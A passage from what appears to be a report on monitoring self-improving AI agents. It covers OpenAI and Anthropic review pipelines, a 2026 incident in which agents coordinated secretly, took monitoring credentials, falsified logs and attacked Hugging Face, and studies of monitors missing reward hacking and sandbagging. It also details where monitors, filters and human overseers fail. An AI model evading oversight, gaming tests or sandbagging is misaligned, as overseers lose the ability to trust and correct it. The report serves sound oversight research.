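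The daily summary should also give the overseer four figures about the monitoring itself: the share of model outputs that are monitored, the share of planted attacks that reach a human reviewer, the share of those that the reviewer escalates, and the time between an attack and its detection. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, recommends that companies publish these figures. It adds that the second and third are informative only if the planted attacks resemble real ones.

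Ezell and colleagues recommend that the stored record include the complete, timestamped inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, details of how the agent used each tool, and a log of the changes in each new version. Because such records can contain private information, they propose that the company keep them for a limited period by default and extend it if needed for an investigation. They cite Anthropic's 2025 default of storing users' inputs and outputs for 30 days as an example of current practice.

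Thirty days would be too short a time to keep a self-improving agent's records. At OpenAI, agents left their first message on an improvised message board on 12 May 2026, and the investigation that uncovered the attack on Hugging Face began 68 days later. Anthropic's earliest incident took even longer to discover. It would make more sense to keep a version's records while any of its descendants is in use, because a fault in version 41 may still be present in version 400.

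The agent must not be able to reach the stored reports either. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents in the July incident obtained credentials for the OpenAI monitoring tool that had raised an alert about them in June.

### The monitors at OpenAI and Anthropic

GovAI knows of only two companies that have published information about how they monitor their own agents after the fact. Both companies have an AI model read agents' records and pass suspicious cases to people, though neither system was built for an agent that rewrites itself.

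In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor, built on GPT-5.4 Thinking, that reviews the sessions of the company's internal coding agents. According to Tarre, it reads the whole conversation, including the chain of thought, tool calls and their results. Within 30 minutes of a session ending, it assigns a category and a severity level, and if something looks wrong, it alerts the teams responsible for safety oversight and security incidents. It covers more than 99.9% of the traffic, and most of the rest comes from unusual or local set-ups.

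As Tarre describes it, the monitor reads and judges but does not write or act, and it reports to humans, so it comes close to meeting the first three of the four conditions. It is less clear whether it meets the fourth, because internal coding agents can inspect the code behind some safeguards and sometimes try to change it.

In its first five months, the monitor read tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 led to alerts of moderate severity, or six or seven a day, which a team can manage. Many of these came from OpenAI's own tests, and no real session reached the highest severity level. It is hard to tell how reassuring these figures are, because OpenAI says it can't yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in ordinary use. OpenAI also says the monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, but GovAI points out that this is weak evidence if employees notice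 only obvious misbehaviour.

The 30-minute delay starts when the session ends, so a report on something the agent did in the first minute of a six-hour session can arrive nearly six and a half hours later. Carlucci and colleagues note that reviewers may accept an agent's code before the monitor's score arrives. If the invented agent's sessions each last an hour and end with a new version, the report on version 41 could arrive when version 42 is half finished.

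Anthropic's system has more layers. As the company's April risk update describes it, records pass through four stages:

1. A first monitor reads what a model writes, including its reasoning, without the text the model was given. It covers all responses with extended reasoning from the most common agent scaffolds, and 5% of those from elsewhere that show signs of tool use.
2. A second monitor reads the input as well. It takes samples of the traffic, plus everything that the first monitor flagged.
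3. A filter removes common kinds of false alarm. For the second monitor, it discards 95% of the flags.
4. A summarising tool picks out the most worrying of the remaining cases for researchers, who read about 50 full records a week.

The filter keeps the work manageable, but it can discard real problems. When Anthropic added five records of staged misbehaviour to a day's traffic, four reached the researchers. The test was small, and the company did not run a similar one for the first monitor's flags. The monitor also flagged exchanges from two real incidents in which Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster, but these never reached a researcher, probably because the filter concentrates on a few especially dangerous kinds of behaviour.

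If an overseer uses a filter like this, the daily summary should list how many flags of each kind the filter discarded. "Deleted other people's jobs: 2" would have taken one line. The stored record should keep the discarded reports so that an investigator can find them later.

At the end of the pipeline, Anthropic's staff report strange behaviour on the company's internal Slack and decide how much effort to put into investigating it. This shows a finding to many people quickly, but may leave nobody responsible for answering it. An agent with access to that Slack might also be able to read the report, so reports about a self-improving agent would need a channel it can't access.

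Both companies changed their monitoring after the incidents of July 2026. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI promises considerably more computing power for monitoring the chain of thought, so that it can intervene faster. It also promises more isolated test environments and tighter limits on internet access. Investigators also used their findings to make the monitor better at detecting the kinds of behaviour involved.

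Anthropic built a classifier that monitors evaluations in real time. If a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. The company added a similar classifier to its riskier training environments, modified so that training would not reward models for evading it. It also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal uses of its most advanced agents. Outside organisations that test its models without the usual cyber safeguards should now use a monitor that alerts a human and stops the run if the model exceeds the limits of the exercise.

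Both companies therefore decided that reading the records afterwards was not enough, at least for evaluations of dangerous skills. Anthropic's new classifier breaks the judgement-only condition outright, but it responds only to a narrow set of events that people specified in advance, much like a pause rule, and a human is still told about each one. The broader monitoring still reviews everything else after the fact.

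### Someone who can pause the agent

At OpenAI, warnings reached people several times before anyone stopped the agents. One team first noticed the message board in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that responders traced it to agents using the message board. The on-call staff decided not to stop the evaluation. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had caused an outage, the security team opened an incident. The team later rebuilt the affected service, and the evaluations resumed. OpenAI says the leaders handling that incident did not know about the message board or what it meant. The attack on Hugging Face began within a week.

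The people deciding what to do in July did not know about the message board. A shared record of earlier findings might have solved this where a better monitor would not have, particularly if the May observation had been attached to the alert of 27 June. OpenAI concluded in hindsight that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

Outsiders often cannot tell who is supposed to act on a warning. Carlucci and colleagues reviewed AI companies' published safety frameworks, along with related laws and reports, and listed who is responsible for each action. They found nobody named as responsible for pausing or restricting a model, or for reporting incidents. The documents name someone who may expand a model's use before an audit, but nobody who may reduce it. The companies may well have assigned these jobs without saying so publicly. Casar similarly asked Anthropic in a letter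 whether anyone collected the network logs of the evaluations and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them.

Each report on a self-improving agent should go to a named person who can pause the agent without asking anyone else, because slow decision procedures can make a correct decision come too late, as Carlucci and colleagues point out. Restarting the agent after a serious finding could reasonably require approval from two people.

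The overseer also needs a deputy, and there has to be a route onward if neither responds. For an agent that produces a version every hour, it might work like this:

1. The report goes to the overseer, who has 15 minutes to answer.
2. If there is no answer, it goes to the deputy, who also has 15 minutes.
3. If the deputy doesn't answer either, the program pauses the agent and sends the report to someone senior who is not in charge of the project.

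A deputy in another time zone is more useful than one in the same office, because two people who sleep at the same time or attend the same meetings will often miss the same alerts. The automatic pause in the last step resembles OpenAI's 30-minute rule for flagged processes.

None of this would have helped on 27 June, because the on-call staff did respond and chose to let the evaluation continue. An answer should therefore be a decision to pause or continue, with a reason, not just an acknowledgement. If the overseer decides to continue after a severity 4 finding, the report and the reason should still go to the senior person. This takes a few minutes and makes it harder for one mistaken judgement to decide the outcome.

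Serious cases may also need to go outside the company. The Decoder reports that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wants investigations to answer questions such as which models were involved, under what conditions, which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed, and whether the planned remedies would deal with the cause. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. A monitor's report can supply some of those facts on the first day, but it should not name a cause until someone has investigated.

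The law does not yet guarantee this outside route. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. But The Next Web points out that this duty begins when a company places a model on the market, and OpenAI never released the internal model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. A self-improving agent that a company uses only internally could also fall outside this duty, so the company would have to decide in advance which findings it will report to outsiders.

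## How accurately AI reviewers judge agents' records

Even a complete, well-organised report does little good if its finding is wrong. To measure how often AI reviewers are wrong, researchers need a large collection of agents' records for which people have already worked out what happened.

### METR's labelled transcripts

METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) describes a labeled collection of 10,919 transcripts, each recording one agent's attempt at a task. The transcripts span 21 models and 403 tasks in software and research. The labels mainly cover reward hacking and sandbagging (deliberately doing worse than one could). An agent might sandbag to look harmless in a test of dangerous skills.

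| Transcripts | Number | Origin or check |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 103 | Found in ordinary runs |
| Giving up early and other oddities | About 80 | Found in ordinary runs |
| Sandbagging and similar behaviour | 1,505 | Mostly the result of instructions to misbehave |
| Faultless | 1,014 | Reviewed by hand |
| Presumed faultless | 8,229 | Not reviewed, with perhaps 6% mislabelled |

To test a monitor, METR cut each transcript into chunks, repeated the first five messages in every chunk so that the monitor knew the task, and asked the monitor for a score from 0 to 10 with a reason. The best monitors reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so it ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect monitor.

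An overseer also needs a cut-off above which a score counts as an alarm. METR's staff estimated that they could handle a false-positive rate of about 5% during a typical evaluation. At that rate, the best monitors caught 87% of reward hacks and 78% of sandbagging cases. Because the set had only 103 reward hacks, the 87% figure could easily be off by six points in either direction by chance.

Some of the misses were obvious. In one run, an agent tampered with the measurement behind its score and left a code comment that mentioned the trick. The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the run a 0 and wrote that the agent had not tampered with anything.

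The monitors also rarely gave scores between the extremes of 0 and 10. If a monitor is nearly always certain, the operator can't use its stated confidence to decide whether to alert the overseer, and has to work out from past cases how often each score was right.

Hiding the chain of thought from the monitors made little difference to their detection of reward hacking, which usually shows in the code, though few of those runs had visible reasoning to hide. It made them worse at detecting sandbagging, some of which shows only in the chain of thought. When METR had a model rewrite the reasoning to be shorter, vaguer or in a mixture of languages, the monitors did about as well as with the original.

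The sandbagging results need the most caution. METR looked for sandbagging in its ordinary runs and found none, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to misbehave in various ways without getting caught. The model kept mentioning these instructions in its reasoning, so a second model edited the reasoning, changing "I'm supposed to sabotage this task" to "I want to sabotage this task". A transcript that contains that sentence is easy for a monitor to flag.

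Real sandbagging may look just like an honest attempt by a weaker model, and METR expects that single transcripts will sometimes give no sign of it. Comparing each version's results with the baseline over many tasks is probably a better way to look for sandbagging in a self-improving agent.

### A rerun with newer models

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, repeated the test a year later with GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, alongside two of the original monitors, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano. At a 5% false-positive rate, the strongest monitors caught nearly all reward hacking and about 80% of sandbagging.

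The higher score for detecting reward hacking may not reflect a year's progress. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary of the study, reports a best result of 98% and credits it to GPT-5, which was also METR's best monitor in 2025, when the top figure was 87%. If the summary is right, newer models do not explain the improvement. The two teams may have used different transcripts, since METR published only about two thirds of its collection, and with so few reward hacks, a different selection could change the result considerably.

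Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to review the logs. Hall and Thompson suspect that a reworded prompt would have worked, but they kept METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. Even a capable monitor has a recall of zero if it refuses, so an operator who plans to switch to a newer model should first test it on old records.

Hall and Thompson conclude that AI reviewers are extremely useful for measuring how common bad behaviour is, but are not yet a feasible way to catch nearly every case of it, even with 98% recall.

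### Why most alarms are false

The reason is that faults are rare, as in the example of 1,000 edits. Let b be the base rate, the share of sessions that contain a fault. Let r be the monitor's recall and f its false-positive rate. In N sessions, the monitor raises N × r × b real alarms and N × f × (1 − b) false ones, so

precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

If a monitor with 98% recall and a 5% false-positive rate reads 100,000 sessions, of which 100 are faulty, it flags 98 of the faulty sessions and 4,995 of the 99,900 faultless ones. The overseer receives 5,093 alarms, of which 98 are real, a precision of 1.9%.

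The same monitor would look far better on METR's hand-checked transcripts. Among those that are either reward hacks or faultless runs, about one in eleven is a reward hack, so about two thirds of the monitor's flags would be right.

Checking 5,093 alarms at ten minutes each would take about 850 hours, or 21 working weeks. Better recall would hardly help, because catching all 100 faults would add only two real alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%. OpenAI's internal monitor raises so few alarms that it must use a much stricter cut-off, which normally lowers recall.

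A second monitor could check the first one's alarms. If it had the same two rates and made its mistakes independently, it would confirm 96 of the real alarms and about 250 of the false ones, raising precision to 28%. But if it repeated half of the first monitor's false alarms, about 2,500 would remain and precision would be below 4%.

### Counting faults without finding each one

An overseer who wants to know how common a fault is doesn't have to find out which alarms are false. If q is the share of all sessions that the monitor flags, rearranging the terms above gives

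b = (q − f) / (r − f)

For example, an agent might claim in 10% of its sessions to have finished work that it hasn't. The same monitor would flag 9.8% of all sessions correctly and 4.5% wrongly, or 14.3% in total. The formula gives (14.3 − 5) / (98 − 5), which is 10%. If the monitor's real false-positive rate were 4% and the overseer still assumed 5%, the estimate would be 9%, which is close enough for most purposes.

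The formula fails for very rare faults. In the example with 100 faulty sessions in 100,000, the number of false alarms typically varies by chance by about 70 either way, which could hide most of the 98 true alarms. If the assumed false-positive rate were off by a tenth of a percentage point, the expected number of false alarms would be off by another 100.

Having a person check a random sample of the alarms is better here. A sample of 500 from the 5,093 alarms should contain about ten real ones, which suggests about 100 overall. The true number could reasonably be anywhere from 40 to 160, but the check takes about 83 hours instead of 850, and the estimate is good enough to tell a rare fault from a common one. The overseer still needs an estimate of recall to account for faults the monitor missed.

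Counting flagged sessions is a good way to compare versions of a self-improving agent. If the monitor flags 5% of version 1's sessions and 7% of version 20's, faults have become about two percentage points more common, provided that the monitor's recall and false-positive rate are the same for both versions. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes a project with a similar purpose. The researchers wanted to track whether agents were overselling their success or weakening the checks on their work more or less often, so they had AI judges look for this behaviour in 8,600 real coding transcripts.

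### The Hugging Face investigation

In METR's test, a monitor had to answer a narrow question about one transcript. AI reviewers had a much harder job in the investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, because nobody knew beforehand what they would find. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an unusually frank account of how well they did.

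Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research carried out the investigation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits in July and August. Their main evidence was about 1,300 transcripts, including chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, compares the transcripts alone to 10,000 novels.

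The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed large trees of sub-agents. These reviewers searched for patterns and picked out short passages for the humans to inspect. OpenAI raised the reviewers' limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute and supplied credits for the analysis, and the team used about $400,000 worth. The reviewers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. It was hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings.

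The humans checked what they could and found several kinds of error. One AI reviewer overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. METR expects that other errors remain.

GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. When one agent used stolen credentials in the attack and described this in misleadingly harmless terms, the reviewer's account did not make clear that the agent's behavior was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second reviewer look at the case, and it wrote that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the agent had approval from the "board", which was actually the message board where the agents were planning the attack.

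The sample report includes a field for an innocent explanation. It is sensible to ask a monitor for one, but a monitor that has just read a million tokens of an agent's reasoning could simply repeat the agent's own excuses. The explanation should rest on something outside the agent's account, such as a permission that a human actually gave.

The reviewing model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also run about 5% of the agents in the attack, and an internal OpenAI model ran the rest. The investigators noticed no reviewer lying to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. They also worried that reading so many transcripts of agents cooperating might make a reviewer more inclined to cooperate with those agents.

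It is hard to say how much the shared model mattered. A reviewer might adopt an agent's viewpoint just because the agent's text fills most of its context, and a model from another company might do the same. Having such a model read the same transcripts would help answer the question.

Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and about 7% contained entries that agents had falsified, apparently all in small tests. Reviewers running on GPT-5.6 Sol identified 96 transcripts with falsified entries but missed some that the investigators knew about, so the true share is probably higher.

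Counts were again more reliable than narrative accounts, up to a point. To check how complete their evidence was, the investigators tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to transcripts, and concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. But estimates of how many agents were interested in tampering with their records depended on the definition used. By one classifier's narrow criteria, at least 20% of the agents showed clear interest, while earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%. A monitor that reports how common a fault is should therefore state exactly what it counted.

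Albergotti argues that using AI to keep watch on AI falls short today, and reports that Greenblatt half-jokingly called the investigation a "slop-vestigation". That is a fair description of the tools, but the investigators had no better option. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the reviewers' errors, but that the investigation would have been completely infeasible in six days without AI.

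People who read raw transcripts are not always accurate either. In a test reported in Scale AI's *Detecting and Evaluating Agent Sabotage*, human annotators spent an average of 103 minutes on each transcript and reached an AUROC of 0.65 at spotting hidden sabotage. The best AI monitor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.87. At the annotators' pace, three people would need over four months to read 1,300 transcripts, and those from the Hugging Face incident were probably much longer.

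AI reviewers do far better on shorter documents. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) measured how well models find errors in research papers that evaluate public policies. The first reasoning models found about 30% of the errors. Eighteen months later, in July 2026, Codex 5.6 Sol found 99% on the part of the test with a single error per paper. Judging by its name, this is the model that METR's reviewers ran on a few weeks later, or a closely related one.

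Reading one new version of an agent at a time falls between the two in difficulty. The material is short enough for the monitor to read in full, but nobody can list in advance every way a self-edit might go wrong. The operator can make the job easier by having the monitor answer specific questions about each version as it appears, instead of leaving months of records for an investigation.

### When the monitor shares the agent's model

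The cheapest monitor is often a second copy of the agent's own model, but models may judge their own work too leniently. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research which found that models tend to prefer their own outputs, and sometimes those of related models. One suggested cause is that models give higher ratings to text they find predictable, which includes their own.

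Khullar and colleagues tested ten models, keeping the action the same and changing only where it appeared. In the baseline condition, the model received a piece of code or a proposed action in a new conversation, presented as something the user had supplied. In the other conditions, it appeared in the model's own earlier turn or in the same reply as the model's rating.

Models judged their own work more accurately in a new conversation than in the one where they produced it. When a model rated its own code in a new conversation, it distinguished working from failing code almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the code was in the model's previous turn and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the code in the same reply. In one setting, bias toward its own work made a model five times more likely to approve unsafe code. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated leaking confidential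 documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 after leaking them itself. Giving models more room to reason did not consistently help.

Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect. The bias was also much weaker, or absent, when the action in the model's earlier turn really came from another model or a person. Many tests of monitors use a fixed set of actions from other models or people, so an agent that reviews its own work can do well in the test and worse in actual use.

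These results are mostly encouraging for a separate monitor, because it reads the agent's records in a fresh context. That condition produced the 0.99 result, even though the model was judging its own code. The operator only has to present the records as outside material, never as the monitor's own earlier turns. The results are much worse for agents that act as their own critics. The results also do not settle whether a company's newer models favour its other models, which Hall and Thompson have begun to study.

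A monitor that runs on the same model as the agent will tend to miss the same errors, even if it starts with a fresh context and doesn't favour the agent's work. An agent that checks its own work removes the faults it can see, so those that remain are mostly ones its model tends to overlook.

Using another company's model should reduce this problem but will not remove it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. This happened substantially more often when the models shared a developer or base architecture, but also when each model was more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve, and its preliminary analysis suggests that a different architecture may not be enough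 to prevent this. Both studies used models from early 2025 or before, and exam-style questions are quite unlike an agent's records, so the studies are better evidence that the overlap exists than of its size for a monitor today.

Different models can also fail together because they rely on the same evidence. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) gives the example of three strong models judging an agent that wants to pay a supplier's invoice. If all three read the same invoice e-mail, they amount to one monitor, since a false e-mail can mislead them all. Published designs rarely account for this and usually show every monitor the agent's whole record.

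For a self-improving agent, one monitor could read the code changes, another the results of repeated tests, and a third the network logs. Each would have less information and would probably be less accurate by itself. But a misleading comment in the code could affect only the monitor that reads the code.

### A different model or a more capable one

An operator may have to choose between a strong monitor from the agent's own model family and a weaker one from another family. The monitor's capability matters. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) compares the time horizons of agents and monitors. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes about half the time. When monitors could not read the agent's reasoning, the ratio of the two horizons seemed to predict how often an agent got a hidden side task past the monitor.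 The work is at an early stage and used a small set of tasks.

A weaker monitor can still be more useful than a stronger one if it is more independent of the agent. Imagine that a strong monitor from the agent's model family catches 90% of faults in general but only half of those the agent overlooks, while a weaker monitor from another company catches 70% of both. The first monitor would score higher on a test with planted faults. But if the agent has already removed the faults it could see and 20 remain, the first monitor would catch 10 and the second would catch 14.

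The best way to choose is therefore to test both monitors on real faults from the agent's past versions, ideally ones found because something failed, not because either monitor flagged them. Without such faults to test on, it seems reasonable to prefer the more capable model if the capability gap is large or the chain of thought is hidden, and the other company's model if the two are about equally capable.

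Running both monitors takes more computing time and can also produce more false alarms. If each has a 5% false-positive rate, their mistakes are independent, and the overseer checks everything that either one flags, false alarms in the 100,000-session example rise from about 5,000 to about 9,700. If the overseer checks only what both flag, false alarms nearly disappear, but the overseer misses any fault that only one monitor detects.

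### Making the work easier to review

The operator can also change what the monitor has to read instead of changing the monitor. Winninger (2026) tested this in *Steerability via constraints*, presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML. A small open model, Gemma 4 e4b, reviewed a program of about 500 lines that contained 11 planted backdoors. The program's ordinary tests detected none of them.

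The program had two versions, which behaved identically apart from the backdoors. In the constrained version, automatic tools enforced strict coding rules. For instance, it allowed only labels from a set list, while the ordinary version accepted any text as a label. It also kept functions that affect the outside world separate from the rest, and placed the program's general rules next to the code they applied to instead of in a central document. In half of the trials, the reviewer had a small tool for looking up a function's description and rules.

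| | Without the look-up tool | With the look-up tool |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code | 6 of 11 (54.5%) | 9 of 11 (81.8%) |
| Constrained code | 9 of 11 (81.8%) | 10 of 11 (90.9%) |

The reviewer answered a few narrow questions about each function in turn, such as whether the code matched its description. Most of the gain came from three backdoors that broke a rule applying to the whole program. The reviewer found none of them in the ordinary code without the tool, and all three in the constrained code. Precision was 100% for the ordinary code, 88.9% for the constrained code without the tool, and 95.7% for the constrained code with it. Winninger suggests that a reviewer given the rules but no easy way to check them flags too much.

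The rise from 54.5% to 90.9% is a difference of only four backdoors, so it is a promising hint at best. Winninger calls the experiment preliminary and acknowledges that it does not separate the effect of the constraints from that of placing the rules beside the code. In an earlier attempt, which used a single general prompt instead of the narrow questions, the reviewer found fewer backdoors in the constrained code with the tool (four of eight) than in the ordinary code without it (five of eight).

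Still, the idea is easy to try on a self-improving agent, because a program can check each new version before the monitor reads it and reject any that breaks the coding rules. The agent must not be able to edit the rules or the program that enforces them, or a later version may loosen them to get its code through, as version 41 did with its test in the invented example.

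## How human overseers use and misuse the reports

However accurate the monitor is, a person has to decide what to do about each report, and people mishandle reports in fairly predictable ways. It therefore makes sense to examine the overseer, too, as a part of the system that can fail.

Automation bias leads an overseer to trust the monitor too much and discount evidence against it. Alarm fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from handling many alarms, most of them false, and it leads an overseer to trust the monitor too little. Overseers can also lose the skill of judging edits because the monitor now does most of that work, and then they cannot judge an edit properly even with full attention.

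| | Report of a real fault | False alarm | Fault the monitor missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Accepts the report | Accepts it and undoes a good edit | Assumes the edit is fine |
| Alarm fatigue | Dismisses the report | Dismisses it, correctly but by luck | Has no attention left to look |
| Loss of skill | May misjudge it | May misjudge it | Might not recognise the fault |

### Accepting the monitor's word

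The most relevant evidence on automation bias comes from Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). The researchers paid people online to check whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. Some worked alone, and others had help from an AI fact-checker that showed them varying amounts of its work. The researchers looked closely at 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was unsure and was right only about 60% of the time.

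People who saw the fact-checker's evidence, reasoning and verdict were correct 86% of the time when the fact-checker was right, compared with 71.3% for people working alone. They did significantly worse than people working alone when it was wrong, and overall the help made no clear difference. People who saw only search results and quotations from web pages did better than those working alone when the verdict they weren't shown was right (79.3%), and no worse when it was wrong (64.0% compared with 61.5%).

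These people were not experts, and a sentence is easier to check than a change to an agent's code. An overseer probably knows more and has more at stake, but expertise only partly protects against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The very experienced radiologists were right about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. The inexperienced ones were right about 80% and 20% of the time.

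The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. If accepting a report takes one click and disputing it means reading 38 lines of code, a busy overseer will probably accept too many reports.

A related problem is anchoring, in which people's answers shift towards the first answer they see. If the overseer reads "the agent loosened a test that its new code was failing" before looking at the test, the change will probably look suspicious. If the overseer first reads the agent's comment that it "relaxed the test to allow harmless spacing changes", the same change may look reasonable. Carlucci and colleagues warned that explanations written by agents can have this effect. Jain and colleagues' results suggest that a monitor's explanations can mislead in the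 same way, although their experiment varied what people saw, not the order in which they saw it.

Explanations in a report can help the overseer when they are easy to check. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. If a report points to line 88 of a test file, the overseer can check it in a minute, whereas a fluent paragraph about the agent's likely intentions gives them nothing they can check that quickly.

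AI reviewers have a similar weakness. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reports that a false claim from an earlier screening can change an AI judge's verdict even when the judge can inspect the evidence. A second monitor that reads the first one's finding is therefore not an independent check. Suppressing the influence of earlier claims can also remove helpful corrections, so telling the judge to ignore them is not a simple solution.

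### When most alarms are false

Security analysts have dealt with false alarms for decades. *Cry Wolf* (2020) notes that software for detecting network intrusions often has a false alarm rate above 95%, so analysts may have to evaluate hundreds or thousands of them. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* (2026) cites a burnout rate of 71% among staff in security operations centres. Srikumar and Nguyen, who wrote it, expect the same difficulty with AI agents, where a reviewer also needs to know the agent's field.

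In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, Layman and Roden (2023) asked 51 people to sort simulated security alarms into true and false. For one group, 50% of the alarms were false, and for the other, 86%. The group with more false alarms had 47% lower median precision and was 40% slower. The two groups did not differ significantly in the share of real attacks they recognised.

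The larger share of false alarms could account for the entire fall in precision. An analyst who confirms 80% of real alarms and 20% of false ones would have a precision of 80% in the first group and 39% in the second, despite being equally careful in both. The slower work is better evidence that false alarms did harm.

The experiment shows that false alarms did some harm, but not that they made people stop noticing real attacks. The study was also small, and a controlled exercise cannot reproduce months of interrupted nights. Its proportions of false alarms are realistic for a monitor, since 75% of the reports were false in the example of 1,000 edits, and the figure can exceed 98% when faults are rarer. However, an overseer of a self-improving agent may get only a few reports a week, which leaves more time for each one than most security analysts have.

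### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on automated industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described why a person who handles only the exceptions may handle them badly. She pointed out that designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to a human operator. The operator then spends most of the time watching and has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which is when the job is hardest.

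Monitoring does little to keep overseers ready to step in. According to the research Bainbridge cites, even highly motivated people can watch a source where little happens for only about half an hour before their visual attention lapses. Skills also fade without use, and knowledge that people seldom need becomes harder to recall. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had learned by running them manually, and that later operators would lack this experience. Most of today's overseers of coding agents learned by writing code themselves, but their successors may not.

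Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An overseer who is woken at 3 a.m. and has 15 minutes to answer can reasonably decide to pause the agent, but should not be expected to work out what went wrong.

The comparison with a chemical plant is imperfect. The overseer's task is easier than a plant operator's in one way, because a code change stays the same while the overseer reads it, whereas a chemical process keeps running. It is harder in another way, because a plant changes little from year to year, but an overseer who last read the agent's code at version 12 may remember it perfectly and still know little about version 41.

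Some of the few measurements of skill loss from AI come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports the results of a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who examined patients' bowels for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In the three months before the clinics introduced AI assistance, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in examinations they did without the AI. The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall.

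A later Norwegian trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they used the AI and 27.2% after they stopped. Three of the six got worse and three got better. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI, but showed no significant gain or loss after it was removed.

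The trials used different measures, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest another reason for the disagreement. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the loss of skill may be temporary. An overseer is in the Polish doctors' position, because the monitor stays in use. The overseer may also lose more practice than either group, since the doctors still performed every examination themselves.

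### How developers oversee agents now

There is less evidence about people who oversee AI agents, but one interview study, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), describes what some of them do. Its 17 participants were developers interviewed in July and August 2025. Twelve used agents every day, and 13 had been programming for at least seven years.

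The developers set limits and standing instructions before giving an agent work, planned tasks with it, and reviewed its output afterwards. They rarely watched it in real time. Most never deliberately read its reasoning, and those who looked usually skimmed. The researchers suspect this was partly because the developers gave agents small tasks, which finished quickly and were easier to check at the end.

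Reviewing at the end was hard too. The developers found it slow to understand code they hadn't written, and each time an agent corrected something, they had to consider the whole change again. They coped by using four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed outputs and summaries for anything odd.
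- They trusted the agent when they did not know the subject. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the lines "looked legit".

These shortcuts are often sensible for small jobs, but several are less reliable when an agent is improving itself. In the invented example, version 41 passed its test because the agent had loosened the test. The monitor flagged the edit for that reason, but an overseer who relies on passing tests would accept it. One developer gave the same task to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, but agreement is weaker evidence than it seems if the agents make the same mistakes.

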